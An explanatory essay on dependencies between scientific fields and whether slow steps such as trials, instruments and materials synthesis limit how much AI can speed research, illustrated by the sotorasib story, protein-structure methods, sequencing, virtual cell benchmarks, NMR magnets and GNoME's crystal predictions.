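# Dependencies between scientific fields and whether slow fields cap overall progress

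## What it means for one scientific field to depend on another

One scientific field depends on another when it needs the other's output to make progress. Fields do much of their work with things that other fields made. A biologist looks at cells through a microscope built on the physics of light, an oncologist reads trial results with statistical methods, and a chemist identifies a new compound on a machine that grew out of nuclear physics.

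These dependencies matter more now because artificial intelligence speeds up research unevenly. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that extremely capable AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking makes up nearly all the work. He thinks the gain may be modest in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take a large share. A lagging field is a field or research facility that automation speeds up much less than the fields that depend on it or supply it. If Jones is right, the fast fields will still depend on lagging ones.

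A field can need another at the start of its work or at the end. In a supply dependency, the other field provides something the work needs before it can begin, such as a microscope or a catalyst (a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up). When the supplying field lags, researchers who depend on it have ideas and time but lack the means to test their ideas. They rarely stop working. *Advanced Research Instrumentation and Facilities* (2006), a US National Academies report, quotes a scientist who expected that, without steady support for instruments, young researchers would move to safer, less important projects. Because researchers keep publishing, the shortage is hard to see from outside.

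In a test dependency, a result doesn't count until the other field or facility has checked it. A company cannot sell a new medicine until trials in patients have shown that it works. When testing falls behind, unchecked results pile up, and researchers lose feedback that would have improved their next attempt. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that testing a drug or a computer chip takes physical processes, whereas an AI system writing software can repeat the whole cycle, including tests, thousands of times on a computer.

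### What passes between fields

Fields supply one another with instruments, materials, data, methods and tests.

- Instruments: in the 1950s physicists studied how atomic nuclei behave in magnetic fields, with no application in view. Chemists adopted the technique, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), to work out the structure of molecules, and hospitals now use the same effect in MRI scanners. According to the National Academies, the best commercial NMR machines became 30 times more sensitive between 1980 and the mid-2000s. Measuring time falls with the square of sensitivity, so a chemist could record a spectrum 900 times faster.
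- Materials: stronger magnets make better NMR machines, and the strongest magnets need superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance. The same committee expected the next generation of machines to require a concerted effort in superconductor physics.
- Data: since 1971 structural biologists have placed the protein shapes they measure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, learned from that archive. Burley, Wu-Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of structural biology and the protein data bank*, hold that nobody could have developed it otherwise. Burley directs the archive's US centre, but on this point the claim is hard to dispute.
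- Methods: Yan, Ding and colleagues (2012), in *A bird's-eye view of scientific trading*, treated citations between subject categories as exports and imports of knowledge. In 2009 papers in statistics and probability received about 1.5 citations for each one they gave. A citation records use, which is weaker than need: a biologist may cite a method that she could have done without.
- Tests: a chip designer depends on a fabrication plant, because a layout that works in simulation still has to work in silicon.

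### From a mutation to a cancer drug

Dependencies form chains. In a footnote, Jones lists steps that might lead to a new cancer drug. Researchers identify a mutation that drives the cancer and determine the structure and function of the protein it affects. They study how cells modify that protein after making it, for instance by attaching phosphate groups that change its activity. For this they may use NMR, cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins with a beam of electrons, and mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. Then they look for a compound that disrupts the cancer's signalling strongly enough and has few side effects, and test it in cells, animals and finally humans.

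The history of sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, follows Jones's general list closely enough to show which field supplied each step.

Knowledge of the mutation came from molecular biology, with help from virology. As Kwan, Piazza and colleagues (2022) recount in *The path to the clinic*, four groups in 1982 used probes made from cancer-causing animal viruses to show that certain human cancer genes matched the viruses' RAS genes. One of these human genes, KRAS, carries the instructions for a protein that acts as a switch for cell growth. A change at the twelfth position of the protein can leave the switch stuck on. In G12C, the variant that sotorasib targets, the amino acid cysteine replaces glycine at that position.

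Structural biologists worked out the shape of KRAS using X-ray crystallography. Their field depends on physics for its X-ray sources and for its electron microscopes, which supplied the structure of a different target, gamma-secretase, the enzyme blocked by the tumour drug nirogacestat. Burley and colleagues date the first structure of a close relative of KRAS to 1990. It helped explain how the switch works, but it gave drug designers little to target. KRAS is small and smooth, and its one obvious pocket holds a natural molecule that binds far too tightly for a drug to displace it. Many researchers came to call the protein undruggable.

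Chemists broke the deadlock in 2013, when Kevan Shokat's laboratory tested small molecular fragments that could bind to the mutant cysteine and found some that settled into a pocket nobody had seen. The pocket did not appear in crystal structures of the protein alone, and it seems to open, or stay open, only when a compound is in it. So the structural biologists needed the chemists' molecules to see the pocket, and the chemists needed the resulting structures to improve the molecules.

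Shokat's best compound then failed to reach KRAS inside living cells, even at a high dose. A successor, ARS-853, reacted with the protein 600 times as fast. Researchers used mass spectrometry, which came to biology from physics and analytical chemistry, to confirm that ARS-853 bound to KRAS within cells. They also used it to check 2,740 cysteine sites on 1,584 proteins for unwanted binding, and only two other proteins reacted significantly.

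Cell biology supplied the cultures for the next tests, and the choice of culture mattered. Cancer cells in flat layers appeared to need KRAS much less than they did in live animals, and cells in three-dimensional clusters were a better guide to the animal results. Pharmacology and animal research then showed that ARS-853 broke down quickly in the blood and did too little against tumours in mice. A redesigned compound, ARS-1620, worked in mice, and the drug company Amgen used its structure and a second hidden pocket to make sotorasib. In one experiment, sotorasib alone cleared the tumours in one of ten mice, a drug that releases the immune system also cleared them in one, and the two together cleared them in nine.

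Clinical research, which required hospitals and volunteers, came last. *Treatment Strategies for KRAS-Mutated Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer* dates the start of the drug's first human trial to August 2018. In the second phase, with 126 patients, tumours responded in 37.1% and median survival was 12.5 months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug on 28 May 2021.

Regulators approved sotorasib 39 years after the discovery of the mutation, and 31 of those years passed before anyone found a place for a drug to bind. The human trials took less than three. For most of this history researchers had no molecule to test, so clinical trials, which people often blame for slowing medicine down, were not the main delay. This is only one success, though, and regulators put sotorasib through an accelerated procedure, so it proves little about the ordinary case. *Quantum computing applications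 in drug discovery* gives 10 to 15 years as the typical span of the whole pipeline, at a cost that often exceeds one to two billion dollars, and most candidates fail.

Sotorasib could help few people with pancreatic cancer, because fewer than 1% of pancreatic cancers carry the G12C variant. On 26 August, the FDA (2026) announced its approval of daraxonrasib, a pill that acts on several variants, for advanced pancreatic cancer. According to KPBS's *FDA approves landmark pancreatic cancer drug that's shown to improve survival* (2026), the company randomly assigned 500 patients to the pill or to more chemotherapy. Median survival was 13.2 months with the pill and 6.7 months with chemotherapy. The company could build on four decades of public knowledge about RAS, but it still had to run its own trial. The two kinds of dependency generally differ in this way, because a structure in a public archive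 serves every later project, while each new drug needs its own patients. If AI multiplies the number of promising molecules, demand for trials will grow with it, but demand for new protein structures may not necessarily grow.

### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

A lagging field matters more when nothing can take its place. Two inputs are complements when they are useful only together, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Mouse experiments and patient trials are complements, because more mouse experiments can't make up for a missing trial. Measured and computed protein structures are partly substitutes, because Burley and colleagues rate the predictions of AlphaFold2 and similar tools as comparable in accuracy to lower-resolution experimental structures.

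Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which users shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If patient trials become 10% more expensive relative to computing and researchers run 5% fewer trials per unit of computing, the elasticity is about 0.5. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are called complements, and the one that becomes more expensive takes a growing share of the budget even though people use relatively less of it. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are called substitutes, and spending shifts toward the one that has become relatively cheaper.

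A bottleneck is the input whose scarcity currently limits output, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. Solving one bottleneck can expose another. In developing drugs against KRAS, the bottleneck was first a place to bind, then a compound that worked inside cells, then one that lasted in the blood of a mouse, then evidence from patients.

A large gain at one step of a process may do little for the whole if that step was not the bottleneck. Burley and colleagues looked at 34 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2019 and 2023. The archive held a structure of the target protein for every one, and the median time from the first such structure to approval exceeded 17 years. A tool that delivered the first structure overnight would have shortened only the time before that structure, not the years that followed. However, all 34 drugs are successes, and some proteins may be missing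 from the list because nobody could determine their structure. If so, prediction could help most with targets the list leaves out. Jones, arguing on different grounds, also judges that AlphaFold is a radical gain on a narrow set of tasks and does not by itself speed up drug design very much.

### Two kinds of cap

People who say that slow fields will cap progress can mean two things. One is a cap on the level, which limits how many times faster research can become. Suppose a project needs five years of laboratory and computer work followed by five years of trials. If AI reduced the first part to nothing, the project would take five years instead of ten. Research would be twice as fast, and no further improvement in AI could make it faster as long as the trials still took five years.

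Now suppose that the trials become 3% faster every year. There is no longer a fixed ceiling, and given enough time research could become ten or a hundred times faster. But once everything else is nearly instantaneous, the whole project can speed up by only about 3% a year, which means a doubling roughly every 23 years. The trials then cap the long-run growth rate of research speed. The limits in Jones's model are mostly fixed ceilings, while the economist William Baumol's argument about slowly improving industries concerns caps on the growth rate.

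The imaginary project assumes that the two parts follow strictly one after the other and that nothing can replace either. Real research is looser, and both assumptions are open to dispute. They raise the question of how much faster a project becomes if AI speeds up some of its steps many times over and others hardly at all.

Whether slow fields cap overall progress depends on how progress is measured, and different measures can give different answers. One can count papers, patents or cures, or look at productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Research on KRAS advanced throughout the 1980s and 1990s if measured by papers, but it produced no medicine acting directly on the protein until 2021. The Protein Data Bank grew from seven structures in 1971 to more than 220,000 in the spring of 2024, some 30,000 times as many, and cancer treatment has not advanced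 at that pace. Jones leaves the outcome in his model open for this reason. It can be as narrow as the structure of one protein or as broad as how long people live. A broader outcome usually depends on more links, so there are more chances for one of them to be slow.

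## How biology depends on its instruments

Biologists determined most of the structures in the Protein Data Bank using X-rays from particle accelerators, a type of machine that physicists first built to collide electrons with other particles. They started with X-rays that the physics experiments gave off as a byproduct, and over about fifty years they built up the archive that AlphaFold was trained on.

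### Crystals, X-rays and the archive

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Light microscopes can't show that shape in detail, because neighbouring atoms are only one or two ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) apart and the wavelength of visible light is thousands of times longer. X-rays have a suitable wavelength, but a single molecule scatters too few of them to measure. Crystallographers therefore grow crystals containing billions of copies of the protein. Because the copies are arranged regularly, the X-rays they scatter reinforce one another in certain directions and form a pattern of spots, from which a computer can calculate a map of the molecule's electrons.

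The calculation treats the map as a sum of waves, one for each spot. It requires the height of each wave, which follows from the spot's brightness, and its phase, meaning where its crests fall relative to those of the other waves. Detectors record brightness but not phase. Early crystallographers recovered the phases by adding heavy atoms to the crystal and comparing the patterns with and without them, but this did not work for every protein.

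Physics helped with both the X-ray brightness and the phases. Electrons travelling round a ring at nearly the speed of light give off intense X-rays where magnets bend their path. Hodgson (2026), in *Synchrotron structural biology at SSRL, the beginning and beyond*, recalls that his group at Stanford began using these X-rays in late 1974. The ring, called SPEAR, was operated for particle physics, and the X-ray users were "parasitic" on it. His group squeezed a camera into an enclosure that a Caltech team had built for a different kind of experiment, and collected data about 60 times faster than with a good laboratory X-ray tube.

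The new source was also tunable. Metal atoms scatter X-rays differently near certain wavelengths, so a crystallographer can record one crystal at several wavelengths and work out the phases from the differences. In 1988 Hodgson and his collaborators published the structure of a copper protein from cucumbers, which they had solved this way with about eight days of measurement. Crystals of the protein had been available for more than a decade, but every other method had failed.

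Biologists took a long time to adopt the machines. By Hodgson's count from the archive, about 1% of new crystal structures relied on synchrotrons (the general name for these X-ray sources) in 1994, 50% in 1999 and more than 90% each year since 2016. The shift also depended on improvements beyond the rings themselves. Engineers replaced photographic film with electronic detectors, including one type adapted from particle physics. Hodgson's centre built a robot that mounts a frozen crystal in about 80 seconds, and from 2005 its users could run experiments from their own laboratories. Hodgson led much of this work and thinks highly of it, but Burley, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Protein Data Bank*, report much the same shift.

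Brighter X-rays made crystallography faster without making its pictures much sharper. According to the 2022 review by Burley and colleagues, the median resolution of new crystal structures (roughly, the finest detail they show, so smaller is better) was about 2 Å in 1990 and has hardly changed since. They attribute this to the crystals, in which the molecules never line up perfectly. Output also levelled off, at around 10,000 crystal structures a year since the mid-2010s. The X-ray source was no longer the bottleneck, and growing good crystals was as hard as ever.

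By the end of February 2026 the Protein Data Bank held more than 250,000 entries, according to RCSB PDB, its US data centre. Burley and colleagues estimated in 2022 that replacing an average structure would cost $100,000, which put the replacement cost of the whole archive at nearly $20 billion. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gives a lower figure, about $70,000 per structure, for centres that determined structures in bulk. Both figures estimate the cost of redoing the work, and they probably leave out much of the cost of the accelerators, which governments built partly for other reasons. Either way, the public paid billions of dollars for data that model developers could use for free.

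### What AlphaFold replaced

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape by comparing its amino acid sequence with those of related proteins in other species, because two positions that tend to change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein. It therefore depends on an archive of sequences as well as one of measured shapes. In 2020 it entered CASP, a contest held every two years to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction* reports that it beat the other methods by a wide margin.

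That result is now six years old. In 2021, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a public database with some 300,000 predictions, and *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* reports more than 214 million. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 3 extended prediction to proteins bound to other molecules. It too was trained on the Protein Data Bank, using a copy downloaded on 12 January 2023, according to *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*.

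Laboratories released 17,589 new structures in 2025. At that rate, measuring the 214 million proteins AlphaFold has predicted would take about 12,000 years and, at $100,000 each, cost some $21 trillion. These figures overstate what AlphaFold saved, because many of the proteins are closely related and nobody would have tried to measure them all. In practice, AlphaFold has replaced laboratory work in producing the first model of a single protein. A biologist who once had to wait for a crystallographer, or go without, can now start from a predicted shape and design experiments around it.

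Motion is one of several things that still need measurement. Many proteins work by changing shape, and a single predicted structure shows only one pose. For example, Subramaniam, Kühlbrandt and Henderson (2026), in *Cryo-EM*, describe images taken inside mitochondria that distinguished six rotor positions in ATP synthase, the rotating enzyme that makes most of a cell's chemical fuel. AlphaFold2 learned mostly from crystals, which are a poor guide to motion. Molecules in a crystal press against their neighbours in ways that can distort them, so *NMR Spectroscopy for the Validation of AlphaFold2 Structures* checks the predictions against proteins in solution. Subramaniam and colleagues add that the prediction and the crystal structure may both differ from a protein's true shape in the body.

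Biologists also depend on instruments to work out the structures of large protein complexes. The nuclear pore, the gateway between a cell's nucleus and the rest of the cell, has about a thousand protein parts. In 2021 researchers modelled the human version by fitting AlphaFold's predictions of the separate proteins into electron microscope images of the whole pore in cells. Neither the predictions nor the images would have been enough alone. Vallat, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank*, describe a growing class of such structures, which combine several kinds of measurement with computed models because no single technique can resolve them.

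It is even harder to determine what a protein does in a living cell. Its shape does not show when the cell makes it, which molecules it interacts with, or what happens to the cell without it.

Structural biologists have kept measuring new structures since AlphaFold. The worldwide partnership that runs the archive received a record 20,975 in 2025, according to RCSB PDB. Subramaniam and colleagues argue that easily made predictions increase the need for experiments, because experiments are needed to find out which of many plausible structures is right. They also argue that AI developers need far more measured structures to train better models. All three are leading electron microscopists, so they have an interest in making this argument. The deposits are consistent with their view, although a new instrument accounts for much of the growth.

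### A new detector for the electron microscope

The cryo-electron microscope can reveal a protein's structure without crystals. Researchers freeze a thin film of water containing thousands of copies of the protein so fast that the water sets like glass, trapping the copies at random angles. They photograph the copies with an electron beam, and a computer sorts the pictures by angle, averages them and reconstructs the molecule in three dimensions.

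Because electrons destroy the sample, researchers have to use so few of them that each picture is mostly noise, and the detail appears only after averaging a great many copies of the molecule. Large viruses were easier because their shells repeat the same part sixty times or more, so every picture contains many copies. According to *New tools for automated high-resolution cryo-EM structure determination in RELION-3*, these were the only samples for which the method had achieved a resolution better than 4 Å before 2010. (Richard Henderson's group had reached 3.5 Å in 1990, but with proteins arranged in flat crystals.) Crystallographers called the field "blobology". In the interview *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, the microscopist Helen Saibil remembers a crystallographer looking at her screen in Oxford and asking, with pity, whether the image had gone out of focus.

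Much of the trouble came from the camera. Photographic film was inconvenient, and the electronic cameras that followed it had to turn electrons into light first, which blurred the picture and lost signal. Direct electron detectors, which arrived as prototypes in 2012, register the electrons themselves. *Structural Biology*, a history of the field, rates them about five times as sensitive as the cameras they replaced. They also record more than 400 frames a second, which solved a problem that researchers had only just identified. The electron beam makes the ice bulge, so the proteins drift during the exposure and the image smears. With a series of frames, a computer can correct for the drift by aligning them before adding them up.

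Direct detectors had a quick effect. In February 2013, *Ribosome structures to near-atomic resolution from thirty thousand cryo-EM particles*, by Bai, Fernandez and colleagues, reported sharper maps of the ribosome, the cell's protein factory, from almost a hundred times fewer particles than such work had needed. In their 2022 review, Burley and colleagues find that the average resolution of new electron microscopy structures improved from worse than 14 Å in 2013 to better than about 4 Å. The share of new structures that relied on direct detectors rose from about 5% in 2013 to about 99% in 2021.

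This change in resolution made new kinds of structure visible. At 14 Å, a protein looks like a blob. Subramaniam and colleagues explain that the coiled sections of a protein become visible at about 7 Å, its flat strands at about 4.5 Å, most of the side chains that distinguish one amino acid from another at about 3 Å, and individual water molecules at about 2 Å. The average reflects both better instruments and changes in what people chose to photograph, so it is a rough guide to the detector's effect.

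The detector usually gets most of the credit, and it does seem to have been what was missing in 2012. But Burley and colleagues list three other causes: better electron optics, which manufacturers developed for materials scientists and the semiconductor industry; rapid freezing, which biologists worked out in the 1980s; and new software, some of it written to handle the films that the detectors produced. If the detector had arrived in 1980, it would have achieved much less. It made such a difference because it was the bottleneck, with the other parts nearly ready.

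The gains were mostly in proteins that are hard to crystallize, especially those embedded in cell membranes, where many drugs act. *CryoEM in the fast lane of structural biology* (Henderson and Hasnain, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the archive held 8,386 membrane protein structures from cryo-electron microscopy and 6,170 from X-ray crystallography. Across all proteins, *A discussion of cryo-EM terminology* projects that cryo-electron microscopy will match X-ray crystallography in yearly deposits by the end of 2026 or during 2027.

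X-ray crystallography still has an advantage over electron microscopy for fine detail and small proteins. Henderson and Hasnain count 5,266 X-ray structures at resolutions between 1.0 and 1.2 Å but only three from electron microscopy, all three of ferritin, an unusually rigid protein. Proteins lighter than 50 kilodaltons, which include many enzymes, account for less than 2% of electron microscopy maps. The two methods can therefore replace each other for only some proteins, and a biologist studying a small, floppy protein that will not crystallize may still have no good way to see its structure.

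### The price of a genome

DNA sequencing is the opposite case, because it improved so quickly that other steps became the problem. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing one human genome at the centres it funded cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $7 million in late 2007. The centres then switched to machines that photograph millions of DNA fragments at once as chemical reactions copy them, and the cost dropped to around $10,000 by 2011 and a little over $500 in 2022. It fell about 180,000-fold in two decades, halving every 14 months on average. These figures cover producing the sequence but leave out most of the work of interpreting it, which has not become cheaper nearly as fast.

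Cheap sequencing changed what biologists could study. Cancer researchers could sequence thousands of tumours and learn how common each mutation is, which a company needs to know before it designs a drug for a single variant. Other researchers sequenced whole communities of microbes that nobody can grow in a laboratory, DNA from ancient bones, and viruses as they spread through a population. These sequences also supplied the related proteins that AlphaFold compares. Progress in sequencing thus made another field's data more valuable, an effect economists call a spillover.

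The cost of measuring a protein structure shows no comparable fall. The estimate for bulk work was $70,000 in 2009, and the estimate for an average structure was $100,000 in 2022. These figures measure different things and do not establish a trend, but they are hard to reconcile with a cost that halved every year or so. Instruments in neighbouring parts of biology can therefore improve at very different rates, so it matters which of them a project relies on.

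Sequencing a genome also does not establish what its parts do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes OpenGenome2, a collection of about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA that researchers used to train Evo 2, a model that can write new DNA sequences. The report finds that perturbation data, which record how a living system responds when someone interferes with it, are much scarcer than sequence data.

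### Models of whole cells

Perturbation data matter most for virtual cells, which are AI models meant to predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a change in its genes. The aim is to let biologists try thousands of interventions on a computer and take only the best to the lab. Despite the name, most of these models predict only how active each gene will be after the intervention, measured by the amount of RNA the cell copies from it. They leave out the cell's shape, movement and chemistry.

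Observing cells is not enough to train a model of how genes control one another. If two genes are always active together, either might control the other, or a third might control both. More observation of the same kind will not settle which, but switching one of them off usually will. CellFM, a model of gene activity, was trained on 100 million human cells, but researchers have data on a much narrower range of deliberate interventions.

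Perturb-seq, the standard way to produce data on how individual cells respond to genetic changes, combines three technologies. Researchers use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to switch off or turn down a different gene in each cell of a large batch. A microfluidic device then encloses the cells one by one in droplets and attaches a chemical barcode to the RNA of each. A sequencing machine reads the barcodes and the RNA, so that a computer can tell which cell had which change and how its other genes responded. The device can process thousands of cells on each channel in well under an hour, but preparing the cells, sequencing them and analysing the results takes weeks. The procedure also kills the cells, so researchers can't observe the same cell before and after a change and have to compare groups of cells instead.

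In 2022 Jonathan Weissman's laboratory and its collaborators reported a screen of this kind that covered most of the active genes in a human cell line and more than 2.5 million cells. Screening single genes is therefore feasible, but screening combinations is much harder, since about 20,000 human genes make some 200 million pairs. At a hundred cells per pair, a full survey would need 20 billion cells, about 8,000 times as many as that screen, and it would describe one type of cell under one set of conditions. A model that could predict the effects of untested combinations would therefore be very useful.

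Published tests have so far been discouraging. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* found that several well-known models, including GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation, did no better than much simpler methods, one of which always predicts the average response whatever the gene. The paper suggests that earlier results looked good because developers compared their models with weak alternatives. They often used CPA, which was never designed to predict the effect of a gene it had not seen, and the linear model in scGPT's comparison appears to have predicted no change for such genes.

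*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction* used only four datasets, but other studies have found much the same. *Systema* covers ten datasets, five cell lines and three measuring technologies. For a pair of genes, one of its baselines averages the two single-gene results. If the level of some RNA is 10 in cells without the first gene and 6 in cells without the second, the baseline predicts 8 for cells without either. Rules like this performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), who work at the drug company Pfizer, also report a simple baseline that beat the best deep-learning models. Pfizer would gain from models that worked, so it had no obvious reason to understate their performance.

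An average is hard to beat partly because cells respond to many injuries in similar ways. Disabling almost any important gene may slow a cell's growth, and a model that has learned only this shared response will score well on many measures, even if it has learned nothing specific to the gene. The results therefore depend heavily on the measure. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that newer benchmarks have found measures on which the large models do better, and it considers the jury "still out". Most of the models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Results for newer ones, such as the Arc Institute's STATE of 2025, could differ, though Stanford HAI says that current virtual cell models still need experiments to confirm their predictions.

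If the results hold up, there are two possible explanations. The models may lack data, in which case the instruments are the bottleneck and bigger screens will help. Or their design may be wrong, in which case more data of the same kind would add little. The comparison with proteins favours the first explanation. AlphaFold2 had about half a century of measured structures to learn from, and although proteins move, their shapes are a far more stable target than a cell's response, which varies with cell type, dose and time. But this is an argument from analogy, and the benchmarks do not show which explanation is right.

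### Instruments or ideas

Some biologists would say that this overstates the importance of machines, and that the field lacks good ideas about what to measure and why. *Research planner for biology*, an essay on a personal website, similarly argues that experiments stall mainly because people plan them badly and cannot work out what went wrong, and that a faster robot does not fix a flawed experiment.

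The history of protein structure gives some support to the view that biology depends on ideas as well as instruments. The Protein Data Bank grew steadily through the 2010s, but the method of prediction changed abruptly at the end of the decade. AlphaFold2 uses the transformer, a type of neural network that computer scientists introduced in 2017 to process language. Other groups could download the same structures and did not get the same result. The new element was an idea from outside biology. The protein KRAS also suggests that instruments are not the only limit, since structures of its family were available for more than twenty years before chemists thought of a way to find the hidden pocket.

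In crystallography and electron microscopy, though, the idea usually came years before the tools that made it practical. Henderson calculated in 1995 what electron microscopy of single molecules could achieve in theory, and nobody could come close until the detectors arrived seventeen years later. Two physicists showed in 1975 that using two wavelengths could solve the phase problem, but crystallographers needed tunable synchrotrons to make the method routine. Researchers demonstrated in 1969 that cooling protein crystals protects them from X-ray damage, but most crystallographers adopted cooling only in the early 1990s, once they had practical tools for handling frozen samples.

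These cases were all chosen because an instrument turned out to matter, so they cannot show how often a better instrument changes little. Stanford HAI observes more broadly that AI's clearest breakthroughs in science have clustered in fields with strong data infrastructure rather than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models. That pattern fits the view that data are the constraint, but it would also appear if AI researchers preferred problems for which others had already collected the data, as they surely do.

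Ideas and instruments look like complements in most of these histories. If AI makes hypotheses and analysis much easier to produce but microscopes, crystals and cell screens stay about as slow as before, measurement becomes more of a constraint than it is now. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and trained as a biophysicist, is among the more optimistic writers on AI in biology, yet in *Machines of Loving Grace* he names data, the speed of the physical world and the complexity of biology as the main obstacles to applying intelligence to the field. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* takes up his list and concludes that biologists need faster experiments and better datasets.

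Researchers could test this fairly directly with virtual cells by training one model design on successively larger sets of perturbation data and scoring it against the average each time. If its lead grows with the data, biologists should build more machines. If it stays level with the average, they need a better idea of what to model, and paying for more screens would delay the search for one.

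## How chemistry depends on materials, and new materials on synthesis

Chemists need instruments as much as biologists do, and materials often limit what those instruments can do. Materials also catalyze many reactions. The Haber–Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer from nitrogen in the air, uses an iron catalyst that works fast enough only at about 400 to 500 °C. Very little ammonia would form at that temperature under normal pressure, so plants run at more than a hundred atmospheres. Chemists at the German company BASF found the catalyst shortly before the First World War by testing thousands of mixtures, and most plants still use a close descendant of it.

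Separating substances takes special materials too. Chlorine factories use polymer membranes that let sodium ions through but keep the chlorine apart from the caustic soda. Oxygen producers pass air over zeolites, porous crystals that hold nitrogen more tightly than oxygen. To identify the compounds in a mixture, chemists push a sample through a column packed with fine silica particles, and the compounds come out at different times. Smaller particles separate the compounds better but resist the flow far more, so columns improved only as manufacturers learned to make tiny, uniform particles that withstand the higher pressure needed.

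### The magnet in an NMR machine

An NMR machine puts a sample in a strong magnetic field and measures the radio frequencies at which its atomic nuclei respond. Each frequency depends slightly on the neighbouring atoms, so a chemist can work out the molecule's structure. A stronger magnet spreads the frequencies further apart, which helps with large molecules, whose thousands of signals overlap. Sensitivity also rises roughly with the field to the power 1.5, so doubling the field makes the machine about 2.8 times as sensitive and cuts the measuring time to about an eighth.

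Chemists rate these magnets by the frequency at which hydrogen responds. Using niobium-based superconducting coils, manufacturers reached 220 megahertz in the 1960s, 500 around 1979 and 1,000 in 2009, which requires a field of 23.5 tesla. Niobium compounds stop being useful superconductors in fields much stronger than that. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller had discovered a possible replacement, the cuprates, copper-based ceramics that can carry current in far stronger fields.

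Laboratories took up the cuprates at once. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (Nguyen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 167,500 entries from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main record of inorganic crystals that researchers have made, into families of similar structure. The family of doped cuprates has no members from before 1986 and gained about 22 a year afterwards. Magnets took much longer, because they need kilometres of wire and cuprates are brittle. Cuprates also carry current poorly wherever neighbouring crystals are out of line, so engineers had to learn to grow them as a thin, aligned layer on metal tape. They also had to wind coils whose field stays steady to within parts per billion. Commercial machines with a cuprate coil arrived only in 2019, 33 years after the discovery, when St. Jude Children's Research Hospital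 in Memphis received one at 1,100 megahertz. The University of Florence received the first at 1,200 megahertz in 2020.

Detectors and electronics, as well as magnets, held NMR back. Between 1980 and the mid-2000s, magnets advanced from roughly 500 to 900 megahertz, which makes a machine about 2.4 times as sensitive. The National Academies reported a 30-fold gain in sensitivity for those years, and most of the rest came from better detectors and electronics. But nothing fully substitutes for a stronger field when separating crowded signals.

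### How computers predict a crystal

Materials science depends on chemistry in turn, because a material is no use until someone can make it. When a crystal has only been predicted by computer, this is a test dependency, since nobody can be sure of the prediction until a laboratory has made the crystal and checked its structure.

Researchers predict whether a crystal is stable by estimating its energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of calculating how the electrons in a material behave, and comparing it with the energies of competing crystals. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, whose energy is 0.50 electronvolts per atom below that of the pure elements, and someone proposes a new compound, A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of A over, with an average energy 0.25 below the elements. If DFT puts A₃B at 0.30 below,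 the new compound is stable by 0.05. If DFT puts it at 0.20 below, it would release energy by splitting into AB and A. The lowest energies across all compositions form a boundary called the convex hull, and a crystal on the hull counts as stable. A compound may look stable only because the comparison omits a crystal that nobody has thought of yet.

In 2023 DeepMind used AI to do this on a much larger scale, with a neural network called GNoME that estimates stability from the arrangement of atoms. DeepMind trained it using data and methods that the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals hosted by Berkeley Lab, had built up over a decade (Berkeley Lab, 2023). *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the paper that introduced GNoME, reports that 48,000 computationally stable structures were already known, 20,000 from the ICSD's 200,000 entries and the rest from earlier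 computer searches. Google DeepMind (2023) announced 2.2 million new structures, of which it considered 380,000 the most stable. 404 Media quotes the company as calling this "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

DeepMind also reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which is good evidence that the list contains real crystals. This does not give a success rate, because nobody counted the predicted crystals that laboratories tried and failed to make. Because those laboratories worked independently, it also does not show that GNoME helped anyone make a crystal.

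Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, objected that many of GNoME's proposals were trivial variants of known compounds or implausible mixtures of many elements. Nguyen and colleagues later measured how unfamiliar the predictions were in a public sample of 5,000. No formula in the sample matched an ICSD entry from after 1980, and for 96% of them the record had no compound with the same combination of elements. One proposed crystal combines dysprosium, holmium, aluminium, osmium, palladium and platinum. About 61% of the crystals that laboratories reported after 2010 belonged to structural families known by 2010, compared with 36% of the GNoME sample. The Materials Project's predictions, made by conventional calculation, also scored 36%, so the difference is more between computed and made crystals than between AI and older methods.

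The search for new materials aims to find unfamiliar crystals, but a chemist trying to make one has no similar compound whose recipe she could adapt.

### Why a stable prediction is not a recipe

A hull calculation compares energies at absolute zero. It does not specify which powders to mix, how hot to heat them or for how long. It can even exclude useful materials. For example, graphite is the stable form of carbon at ordinary pressure, yet diamonds last indefinitely and factories produce them in bulk.

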